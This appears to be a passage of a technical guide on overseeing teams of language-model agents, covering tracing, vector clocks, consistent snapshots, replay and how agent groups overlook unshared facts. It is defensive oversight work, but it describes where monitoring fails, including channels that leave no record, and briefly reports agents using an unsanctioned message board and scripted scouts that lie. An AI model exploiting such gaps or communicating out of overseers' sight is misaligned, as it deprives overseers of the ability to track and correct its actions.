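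The first program in the chain can make the decision and pass it on in the last two characters of the header. W3C treats this as a recommendation, which a program may ignore if it is overloaded or doesn't trust the sender. Dapper's collectors use another method that needs no communication. Each one uses the same formula to turn the trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the span if the number is below 0.1. All spans in a trace have the same identifier, so every collector makes the same choice.

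Deciding at the start of a request whether to keep its trace adds little overhead, but nobody knows yet how the request will turn out. An overseer who keeps 10% of traces this way loses about nine in ten of the harmful ones. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this rarely matters for busy services, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. This holds for finding slow searches, but an overseer may need to catch a single deletion, and sampling at 10% would probably miss it.

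If the overseer waits until a trace is complete to decide whether to keep it, the overseer can keep every trace that contains an error or a deletion, plus a random tenth of the rest for comparison. The collector must then hold all the records until the trace is complete, which can take days when agents work on long tasks. Other companies' services may also leave gaps. When a program starts a trace but postpones the decision, W3C advises it to mark the trace as unsampled by default, and a service that respects the mark may record nothing.

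A late decision about storage must not delay monitoring. The release trace ends after 18:00, so a monitor that waits for the complete trace can't save the table. The monitor has to check spans as they arrive instead, and some arrive late. Half of Dapper's records reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours.

Most agent teams can avoid this choice by keeping every span and sampling only the text. Even the team of 1,000 agents above produced just 85 megabytes of spans.

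### What a trace can still miss

Keeping every span doesn't help if the connection between two spans was lost. If the scheduler in the release example had not stored the identifiers with the backup job, the failed backup would have started its own trace. The release tree would then show A arranging a backup with nothing after it, which an overseer could easily mistake for success. A program that can't read a header's version number also starts a new trace, as W3C instructs.

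If a trace begins with an agent that never starts work on its own, that suggests an identifier was dropped. If a span's parent is missing from the records, it is more likely that a span was lost. To prevent dropped identifiers, the software that delivers messages and starts jobs should attach the header automatically, because a model asked to copy 32 random characters may leave some out. The header's value is only 55 characters long, so it takes up little storage. But an outside service that sees the same trace identifier in several requests can link them, so a company may want to replace the identifier before a request leaves its network and keep a private record of which identifier replaced which.

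Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. If one agent writes a file and another reads it the next day, no header passes between them and the trace has no parent link. The overseer may notice that the second agent is using a name or number that appears in none of the messages it received. If the file store saves the writer's span identifier with each version of a file, the reader's software can add the missing link. In the AI Village case, such links would have led from each agent that found the empty contact file back to the span in which Claude Sonnet created it. This requires the store to keep old versions and log every read, and reads may far outnumber writes. The log also reveals who opened which file, which can be sensitive. A link shows only that an agent opened a file, not that the contents affected its work.

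Some channels leave no record, such as a direct network connection or an unsanctioned message board like the one in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Google couldn't determine exactly how many of its programs supported tracing, because Dapper couldn't detect those that produced no records. An overseer can look for missing activity by comparing the traces with an independent count. If the model provider bills for 5,000 calls and the traces contain 4,600, coverage (the share of relevant events that reach the overseer's records) is 92% for model calls.

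Recording traffic from outside the agents can recover some of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSight, which uses probes in the operating system to capture model traffic and its effects on the machine. A company can also force all traffic through a gateway and block other connections. External records usually show less about which agent acted and why, so they need to be matched with the internal ones. External recording can also capture private data unrelated to the agents' task, and storing complete traffic takes far more space than storing spans.

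A complete trace may still mislead an overseer about what an agent could see. It may show that A received the backup error last night, although a summary has since replaced that part of A's context. A sharp drop in input tokens from one model call to the next is a good sign of such a change. If the software saves the new text whenever it shortens or resets a context, as well as the text that each call adds, the overseer can rebuild exactly what the agent could see at any call. For a context that shrinks to a 5,000-token summary, the extra record takes about 20 kilobytes. The privacy risk is a bigger drawback than the storage, because the log keeps text that the agent no longer has, including any that someone removed on purpose.

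Even a record of an agent's exact context doesn't show what the agent believed. Suppose A tells the orchestrator that the backup failed, and the orchestrator receives the message but approves the release anyway. It may have overlooked the message or assumed that the retry would finish in time. In either case, the logs show only an action that conflicts with information the orchestrator had received.

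Recording the agent's plans and any reasoning the model exposes can help explain the conflict, but it adds text that may repeat private information. A safeguard that adds less text is to require the agent to state the facts behind a risky action and the span that supports each one. If the orchestrator states that a backup exists and cites span 03, a program can check that span and find the failure. The stated facts may still differ from what led to the decision. Wang and colleagues also describe Watson, a tool that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. An overseer should label such reconstructions as guesses so investigators don't later mistake them for something the agent wrote.

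## Working out the order of events and the state at one moment

Suppose agents A and B share a budget of 100 credits for tool calls. A holds 60 and B holds 40, and A sends 30 to B. An overseer who reads A's balance just before the transfer and B's just after it gets a total of 60 + 70 = 130. Both readings are correct, but the team never had 130 credits. If the overseer instead reads A's balance just after the credits leave and B's just before they arrive, the total is 70, because neither balance includes the 30 in transit.

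The same mistake can cause other false alarms. If A finishes editing a file and hands it to B between the overseer's two checks, the overseer may conclude that both were editing it at once. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a symbol to the state of a whole agent system at time *t*, but an overseer can't read that state directly because every reading takes time to arrive and the team keeps working in the meantime.

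### Which events came first

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. One event happened before another in any of these cases:

1. The same agent did both, one after the other.
2. One event is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from one event to the other.

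Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. One may have occurred an hour earlier by the clock, but it could not have affected the other through any recorded message, and the messages don't show which came first.

Lamport also described logical clocks, which number the events. Each agent keeps a counter, increases it at every event and attaches it to every message. The recipient moves its own counter past the number it receives. If one event happened before another, it always gets a lower number. But concurrent events can also get different numbers, so a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first.

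Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. According to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), Fidge and Mattern invented them independently in 1988–89. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the team, and follows the rules that *The Computer System Trail* (2026) sets out:

1. At every event, the agent adds 1 to its own counter.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches the whole list.
3. When it receives a message, it also compares the attached list with its own and keeps the larger value for each of the other agents.

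Suppose three agents, A, B and C, edit the same configuration file. A edits it and hands it to B, who edits it and tells C. But C has already edited it without telling anyone.

| Event | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| a1: A starts editing | (1, 0, 0) |
| a2: A stops and hands the file to B | (2, 0, 0) |
| b1: B receives the handover and starts editing | (2, 1, 0) |
| b2: B stops and tells C | (2, 2, 0) |
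| c1: C starts editing | (0, 0, 1) |
| c2: C stops | (0, 0, 2) |
| c3: C receives B's message | (2, 2, 3) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. Event a1 therefore happened before c3, although A never wrote to C. Events b1 and c2 are concurrent, because b1 has higher counters for A and B while c2 has a higher counter for C. The overseer can be sure that A and B did not edit the file at the same time. C's edit may have overlapped with A's, B's, both or neither.

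Ordinary clocks can settle many of these open cases. If every machine's clock is within 10 milliseconds of the correct time, two events with timestamps more than 20 milliseconds apart happened in the order their timestamps show. Model calls often take seconds, so this precision is enough for most questions about agents. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* also finds that, under reasonable assumptions, checking conditions with such clocks is more efficient than using the happened-before relation. Vector clocks are still useful when clocks are wrong or timestamps are missing, as some were after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. They also show whether news of an event could have reached an agent before it acted, which timestamps don't.

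### Taking a consistent snapshot

To avoid the false total of 130, the overseer needs a consistent snapshot, which is a record of a global state that could have occurred, in which no message is received before it is sent. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* gives an algorithm that produces one without stopping the team or requiring a common clock. The algorithm assumes that messages arrive intact, in the order sent and after a finite delay. It also assumes that each agent can record its own state in a single step, and that the agent that starts the snapshot can reach every other agent through a chain of channels.

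1. Any agent can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker, a special message that has no effect on the work, on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
2. When another agent receives its first marker, it records its own state before it handles any more messages. It records the channel that delivered the marker as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
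3. After recording its state, each agent lists the messages that arrive on every incoming channel that has not yet delivered a marker. When the marker arrives, the list for that channel is complete. It contains the messages that count as in transit.
4. Once an agent has received a marker on every incoming channel, it sends its recorded state and its lists to the overseer.

Suppose A starts a snapshot just before it sends the 30 credits. It records a balance of 60, sends the marker and then sends the credits. The marker reaches B first, so B records 40 and the total is 100.

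Now suppose B starts the snapshot while the credits are in transit. B records 40 and sends a marker to A, which has already paid and records 30. A's marker reaches B after the credits, so B lists the 30 credits as in transit. The total is again 30 + 40 + 30 = 100. A total of 130 would be possible only if the credits overtook a marker that A had sent before them.

However, the recorded state may never have occurred. Suppose A starts the snapshot by recording its balance of 60 and then sends the 30 credits. Before the marker arrives, B sends 10 credits to A. B then receives the marker and records its balance of 30, and A records the 10 credits as in transit. This state never occurred, because A's balance had already fallen to 30 when B paid. But the payments were concurrent, and if B had paid first, the team would have passed through the recorded state.

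Chandy and Lamport prove that the team could always have gone from its actual state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its actual state at the end. This makes snapshots reliable for detecting stable conditions, which stay true once they become true. If a snapshot shows a deadlock, the deadlock still exists when the snapshot is complete. If it shows none, there was none when the snapshot began, though one may have formed since.

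In the release example, the danger to the table is stable until the release runs, unless someone intervenes. A snapshot taken early in the afternoon would therefore reveal it if the snapshot included the facts from A, B and C. A condition that lasts only a minute, such as two agents editing the same file, can begin and end between snapshots.

### Testing a condition when the order is unknown

To catch conditions that come and go, the overseer can check every state the team might have passed through. *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) describes a method in which each agent reports every change that could affect the condition, together with its vector clock. A monitor then considers every order of events that the clocks allow. The condition "possibly" held if it is true at some point in at least one of these orders, and "definitely" held if it is true at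 some point in all of them.

In the editing example, C and another agent possibly edited the file at the same time, because the messages don't rule it out. The overlap is not definite, since C might have finished before A started. Suppose instead that A sent C a question while editing, C received it and replied during its own edit, and the reply reached A before A finished editing. Then each agent started before the other finished, so their edits definitely overlapped.

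An overseer should take a result of "possibly" seriously. Cooper and Marzullo point out that if an erroneous state was possible, the program almost certainly has a bug, even if the error did not occur this time. The three agents therefore need a lock on the file, whether or not C happened to avoid the error.

Both results concern the past, so the condition may no longer hold when the overseer learns of it. Cooper and Marzullo therefore offer a third test, "currently". An agent may start editing without permission, but before it stops, it must notify the monitor and wait until the monitor has read all the reports already on their way. The monitor can then detect an overlap while it is still happening. The test takes little computation, but the pauses may change how the team behaves.

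Checking "possibly" and "definitely" can take far more computation. In the editing example, A and B can each be in three states and C in four, which gives 36 combinations. The messages rule out 20 of them, such as any in which B has the file before A has handed it over, and the monitor checks the other 16. If five agents have ten events each, every agent has eleven states, counting the one before its first event, so there are up to 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations. Ten such agents have up to 26 billion.

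No known method avoids this growth for every condition. *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (Chase and Garg, 1995) shows that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but a fast way of finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

A very simple team shows why this is hard. Suppose each of 100 agents has a switch that starts off, each agent turns its switch on once, and the agents exchange no messages. Any combination of switch settings could then have occurred at some moment. Checking whether a complicated condition on the switches possibly held therefore means checking whether some assignment of true and false to 100 variables satisfies a logical formula. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete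 problem.

Conditions that join one local test per agent with "and" are much easier. For these, Garg (2020), in *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection*, describes a method that never looks at most of the combinations:

1. For each agent, list in order the states in which its own test is true, with their vector clocks.
2. Take the first state on each list.
3. If one of these states was over before another could begin, discard it and take the next state from the same agent's list. It can't match any later state of the other agent either, so the monitor never has to consider it again.
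4. If no state was over before another could begin, they could all have existed at one moment, and the condition possibly held. If a list runs out first, the condition never held.

To check whether A and B could have edited the file at the same time, the monitor compares the one state in which A is editing with the one in which B is. A's state ended before B's could begin, so the monitor discards A's state. A has no other editing state, so the two could not have edited the file at the same time.

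With *n* agents and *m* states each, the work grows in proportion to *mn*². For five agents with eleven states each, *mn*² is 275, compared with 161,051 possible combinations of states. For 1,000 agents with 1,000 states each, *mn*² is a billion, which a computer can handle.

The condition in the release example has this form, with one test each for A, B and C. Garg notes that a monitor can handle "or" by checking each alternative separately, so "A or B is editing while C is editing" becomes two checks. The number of checks can grow quickly, and a condition with twenty "either this agent or that one" requirements needs more than a million. *On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations* shows that detecting such conditions is NP-complete even when each agent appears in at most one requirement. Mittal offers a partial remedy in *Techniques and Applications of Computation Slicing*.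 For several useful kinds of condition, a program can efficiently shrink the set of candidate states without losing any that satisfy the condition.

### What carries over to language-model agents

An agent's harness, the software that runs its loop and delivers its messages, can do nearly all of this without involving the model. It can number messages to keep them in order, attach vector clocks and respond to markers. It should keep the markers out of the model's context, because Chandy and Lamport require that a snapshot not change the work it records.

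Recording an agent's state all at once is also practical. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) argues against doing this in a busy database, which could complete no transactions while it recorded its state. But an agent's context of 100,000 tokens takes up only about 400 kilobytes, so the harness can copy it between two of the agent's steps. If a model call is in progress, the harness can save the text it sent and note that it is waiting for a reply.

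*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds vector clocks into ZipperGen, a framework for agent workflows. In the main example, one agent tests a code change and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tester reports a pass and later reports a failure, but the second report is still in transit when the committer decides. The committer's check therefore succeeds, and it merges the change. A monitor reading a single log ordered by sending time would have detected the failure and blocked the merge.

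The committer acted correctly on the information it had, but the merge was still a mistake. Vector clocks help an investigator distinguish an agent that ignored a warning from one that had not received it. To prevent the merge, the overseer needs either to receive the tester's reports directly or to have a rule that no one may merge until the tester has finished. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes workflows that build in such an order. If the workflow puts an action after a human's approval, the programs generated for the individual agents preserve that order.

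The checks run quickly, but the data they add to each message grows with the number of agents. In Bollig's code-review example, which has four participants, the monitor takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data rose from 1.1 kilobytes for 2 agents to 17 kilobytes for 32. At that rate, a team of 1,000 would add about half a megabyte to every message. Bollig notes that a monitor can leave out the agents that its conditions don't mention, which would avoid most of this growth.

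Unrecorded channels are a more serious problem. Lamport gives the example of a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes another request on a different computer. The system has no record of the call, so it may put the friend's request first. The same gap can appear when agents share files, as it does in traces, or when a person copies text from one agent's window into another's.

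When links are missing, the monitor includes orders of events that could not have happened, so it reports "possibly" too often and "definitely" too rarely. If the records of each agent's own states are complete and correct, a finding that a condition was impossible is still valid, because adding the missing links could only rule out more orders.

The overseer can close many of these gaps by treating a shared store as another agent. Each write then counts as a message to the store and each read as a message from it, and the store keeps a vector clock with every file. This also helps catch writes based on outdated reads, a problem that slow models make worse. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) models agents that share a memory and take a long time to generate what they write. Suppose two agents both read a shared balance of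 100, think for a minute, spend 30 each and write back 70. The correct balance is 40. The vector clock on the later write would show that its author had not seen the earlier one, so the store could reject the later write.

Like a log, a snapshot of the agents' contexts doesn't show what they concluded. B may have received the message about the 30 credits and still be planning with 40. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot can contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Where possible, the overseer should take balances, file versions and release times from the tools that control them, and use the contexts only to see what information each agent had.

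### Saving and replaying a team's work

Agent software increasingly saves checkpoints, which are recorded states from which work can resume. The system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) saves the contexts, intermediate results and execution status of all its agents at decision points and after each phase. If every agent has stopped and no message is in transit at the end of a phase, the checkpoint is consistent without any markers, but fast agents must wait for slow ones.

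Saving the agents separately is riskier. Suppose A crashes after sending the 30 credits, and its harness restores it from a checkpoint taken before the transfer. If the harness stores A's balance, A has 60 credits again while B still has 70, so the false total of 130 is now the actual total. A may also repeat the payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which compares 12 checkpoint systems, explains that the popular framework LangGraph resumes at the boundary between steps and reruns all later model and tool calls.

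A full checkpoint therefore has to include the environment that the agents act on. *Planarian* (2026) saves an agent's local and remote environments, and lets users or agents return to an earlier version or start a second copy from it. Returning to an earlier version cannot undo the effect of an email that someone has already read. An overseer could use a second copy to find out what a team would do next without giving it access to the real database.

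Replay, by contrast, reconstructs what happened. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, which records every model reply and tool result it can intercept. It also records which events depended on which and, separately, the order in which they happened, because the dependencies alone often allow several orders. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents' software and supplies the recorded results instead of calling the models and tools. It stops if a request differs from the recorded one. It switches back to live calls at a point the investigator chooses.

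The researchers tested this on 536 failed runs of web tasks in three agent frameworks, replaying each run up to the step where it went wrong. The same failure recurred in 81% of replays, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. It recurred in all three attempts for 52% of cases with replay and 41% without. Most of the replayed sections were only two or three steps long, which limited the benefit. Replay raised the reproduction rate by about 10 percentage points for those runs and by 26 points for runs with at least nine replayed steps.

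Rerunning a task gives poor evidence about the original run. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In another case, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the web pages they extracted lacked the data. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. An overseer who checked only the answer would have thought the problem was fixed.

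The outcome of a replay can vary after it switches from recorded to live calls. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers. In another replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run. The recorded part is good evidence of what each agent received and did, but the live part shows only one way the team might have continued. An overseer who wants to know how likely an outcome was has to run the live part many times.

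## Asking the agents what they know

Asking a team for a report takes far less work than joining its logs or replaying its work. At 17:00 on the day of the release, the overseer could ask the orchestrator, "Is the release ready?" The orchestrator would answer yes, because the tests passed. The overseer could also ask all four agents to discuss the question and reply as a group. That answer might be wrong too, even if every agent is honest, because groups often reach a decision without mentioning the facts that should have changed it.

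### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

Psychologists call a group task a hidden profile if the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, but facts known only to individual members reveal the right one. The release becomes a hidden profile once the orchestrator announces that the tests passed. All four agents then have the same reason to go ahead, while A, B and C each know only part of the reason to stop.

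Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, and Candidate A had the most good ones. In some groups, every member read all the attributes. In others, each member read only some of them, although the four members together had the complete list. One version split the information like this:

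| Candidate | Full profile | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative |

Among the groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Only 18% did when the information was split, even though the researchers had told all participants that other members might know things they didn't. In the version above, discussion made the error more common, raising support for B from 61% of members to 75%. All seven groups that chose A with split information included at least two members who preferred A from the start.

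Stasser and Titus give two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more members know it. The second effect can be large even if nobody favours one kind of fact over another. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four members know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, but a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. The release requires three such facts, and the chance that all three come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%.

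The experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* gave group members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time, so conflicting interests are not the cause of these poor choices.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had them all. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report that groups in the meta-analysis decided better if they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew (a correlation of 0.56) and if they spent more of the discussion on those facts (0.25).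 These are only correlations, but they suggest that an overseer should try to get every fact mentioned once before worrying about how long the team discusses it.

Opinions can interfere with the exchange of facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences found the right answer, compared with 7% of groups that started with preferences. Even a complete exchange of facts may not correct someone who has already formed a view. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information and then a transcript of a discussion that contained all the facts. The participants hardly ever found the right answer.

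### The same failure in groups of language models

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a language-model test they first released in 2025. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that two towns have prepared shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a third place, North Hill. One leader knows that the river's level is just below the bridge to the first town, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by car.

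HiddenBench has 65 tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of the 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them. A wrong answer after discussion is therefore more likely to come from poor exchange of information than from the task being too hard.

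To compare models with people, Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants in groups of four for the three tasks they had written.

| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both, but neither did as well as individuals who had all the facts from the start. On the full set of tasks, 15 models averaged 30.1% when groups of agents discussed facts split among them, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% as a single agent. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups.

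Some of this gap may come from the instructions, which limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents had different facts. But when Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed, accuracy on the three tasks rose only to 36.7%, and an instruction to share everything raised it to 46.7%. More discussion didn't reliably help either, since accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, with an improvement of 35 percentage points for three agents and less than one point for seven. The evidence on group size is weaker, because each size above four had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

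Those models date from 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment with newer models, in which groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying property. Each model took part in 400 episodes. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17–36%, less often than a coin toss would. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Mythos 5 had closed much of the gap between groups and a fully informed agent, but an overseer relying on its groups would still have received a wrong or undecided answer in about one case in seven.

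Anthropic found that agents either never mentioned their unshared facts or did not press them once the others agreed. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) also observed agents keeping such information to themselves in the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. When only one member had initially selected a card, groups of people almost always brought it up early in the discussion, but groups of models often never did. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) argues that this doesn't have to mean agents share a human bias. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't assume that a fact held by one agent is available to the team.

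### Giving the facts to one reader

These experiments suggest collecting the agents' facts and giving them to one reader, instead of asking the group for its conclusion. Li and colleagues tested the first step, collecting the facts, on 18 tasks by having software add everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried having an extra agent summarise the discussion after each round, but a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned, and accuracy reached only 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini.

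The reader should be a new agent or a person who hasn't yet formed a view of the plan. The orchestrator has already approved the release, so it is in much the same position as Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants. Their result for people may not hold for models, though.

A discussion sometimes works better than a single reader with all the facts. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on generated travel-planning tasks. When every agent had all the facts but could not discuss them, teams chose correctly in 36.6% of cases. When the facts were split among the agents, teams chose correctly in 49.8% of cases after an ordinary discussion. Most of the models were small, but Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 52% with all the facts and no discussion, and 73% with split facts and discussion. Having the facts in context does not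 help a model that fails to combine them. More reasoning may help, as it did when Chu and Shen's reader received a complete manual of 1,024 entries.

The facts may also not fit in one context. If 1,000 agents each report ten facts of 30 tokens, the reports total 300,000 tokens. The overseer could split the reports evenly among ten readers and ask each for a summary. But if it splits them at random, the chance that one reader gets the reports from A, B and C is about 1%. A reader who has A's report without the other two might leave out the failed backup and its retry as routine.

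Sorting the facts by subject is safer. One reader then reads every original statement about a particular table or release, whichever agent reported it. Trace identifiers help with the sorting if every report includes one. Some facts will belong to several subjects and should go to more than one reader.

In some cases, the overseer can combine the agents' estimates without knowing the facts behind them. Chu and Shen describe a task in which three agents each read a different sensor on the same machine, and each sensor is right 70% of the time. Suppose the chance of a fault is 50% before the sensors are read, and all three then indicate one. Each agent estimates a 70% chance of a fault. The correct way to combine these estimates is to multiply their odds. Multiplying three odds of 7 to 3 gives 343 to 27, or a 93% chance, whereas averaging the estimates gives 70%.

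With this method, two Qwen models reached the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of evidence. The method works because the sensors' errors are unrelated. If the agents have also seen the same inspection report, the overseer must correct for counting that report three times. In the release example, no formula of this kind works, because the failed backup matters only if the script deletes the table before the next backup.

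### When a report may be false

Anyone who collects facts from many agents also collects their mistakes and lies. Anthropic tested how well models notice them. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and could learn about the situation only from four scripted scouts, who each reported on overlapping parts of it. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

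The overlap made the lies detectable, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies, one that averaged every scout's reports and one that stopped using a scout once its reports had contradicted those of two others. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

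Agents do worse on the scout test if they trust a source that the others contradict, and worse on the hidden-profile test if they ignore information that only one source reports. Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. An overseer can avoid this trade-off by treating contradicted reports differently from those that are merely unconfirmed. If only A reports a failed backup and no other agent contradicts it, the overseer should check the backup record. If another agent says the backup worked, a third, independent check can help decide which of them is right.

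The checks have to be independent. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how people in discussions tend to repeat arguments that everyone already knows, so a claim can seem well supported merely because it comes up often. In the AI Village case, several agents believed the missing contact list existed, but they had all relied on the same empty file, so their agreement added no evidence beyond the file itself. The overseer should ask each agent where it learned a fact, and count agents with the same source as one.

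### Deciding when discussion may stop

Reports can't replace every discussion, because agents may have to interpret each other's facts or settle on a new plan. The overseer then has to decide when they have talked enough. Agreement doesn't reliably show that they have, because a team can agree before anyone has mentioned the decisive facts.

Babu and colleagues' system, also called Consilience, controls the discussion from outside. Before each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each possible answer. The system uses these estimates and the transcript to track how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old information, whether it added relevant evidence, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has agreed too early.

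The system then chooses one of four requests. If the group is confident but has little new evidence, it asks an agent to challenge the leading answer. If the agents disagree, it asks one of them to explain why. Both requests go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's. The other two requests, for new evidence and for facts that separate the options, go to the agent that has spoken least. The simplest version uses fixed rules to choose the request. It lets the agents vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only once confidence is high, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature agreement.

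With these rules, 12 models averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when they only took turns speaking. Agents that each had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged about 70%. Dropping the request for facts from agents that had said little reduced accuracy more than dropping any of the other three requests. An overseer can easily copy this request without the rest of the system by refusing to accept a conclusion until every agent has contributed.

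The test for premature agreement can only give a warning in the early rounds. The warning appears when the group is more than 70% confident, the last message added little evidence, and the number of rounds is less than the number of possible answers plus two. A decision to release or wait has two possible answers, so the warning can't appear from the fourth round on. If the agents spent four rounds repeating that the tests had passed, they would no longer trigger the warning, even though they had learned nothing new.

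Consilience also provides a statistical guarantee about the controller's choice of request. The system tries every request on a copy of the discussion and scores each result. A request's regret is how much worse its score is than the best one. For example, the system can set a threshold at the 90th smallest regret from 99 earlier discussions that reached the same round. In a new discussion of the same kind, the regret of the controller's choice will then be within that threshold at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for one round at a time, and Babu and colleagues state that it does not ensure a correct final answer. The trials also require many model calls. With four agents and four requests, each round takes at least 20, because every trial needs one message and four new estimates.

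A fixed script may be nearly as good. For two rounds, Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. Appointing a dissenter was less reliable. On three tasks, one adversarial agent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

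### A procedure for asking

The overseer can combine these methods in five steps.

1. Collect a private written report from every agent before the agents discuss the matter. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes agents that write one answer for the group and another that nobody else sees, because the two may differ. If questions might disrupt the work, the overseer can put them to a copy of the agent restored from a checkpoint.
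2. Ask for facts and their sources, and leave verdicts out. "Is the release ready?" invites a verdict. "What failed, what will your work delete, and what happens at what time?" asks for facts without assuming that the overseer already knows which table is at risk.
3. Ask what would change the plan. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why, which improved both the exchange of information and the decisions in a hiring task. An agent's answer can also show the overseer which question to put to another agent.
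4. Give at least two agents overlapping assignments for each important fact, and have them use different sources. A contradiction between two agents shows that something is wrong, and a third can help find out what.
5. Check the reports against the records, starting with any fact that would stop the plan and any reassurance on which the plan depends.

In the release example, the wording of the question makes a large difference even though every reply is honest.

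| Agent | Reply to "Is the release ready?" | Reply to the request for facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, the backup job is set up. | Last night's backup failed. The retry is at 22:00. |
| B | Yes, the script is finished. | The script deletes a table. |
| C | Yes, it is in the calendar. | The release goes out at 18:00. |
| Orchestrator | Yes, the tests passed. | The tests passed on a practice copy. |

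A new reader given the right-hand column can see that the deletion comes four hours before the retry. The third step is a second chance to notice this. If the overseer asks B to suppose that the release has lost data, B can answer that its script would cause this if the table had no backup. The overseer then knows to ask A whether the table has a backup.

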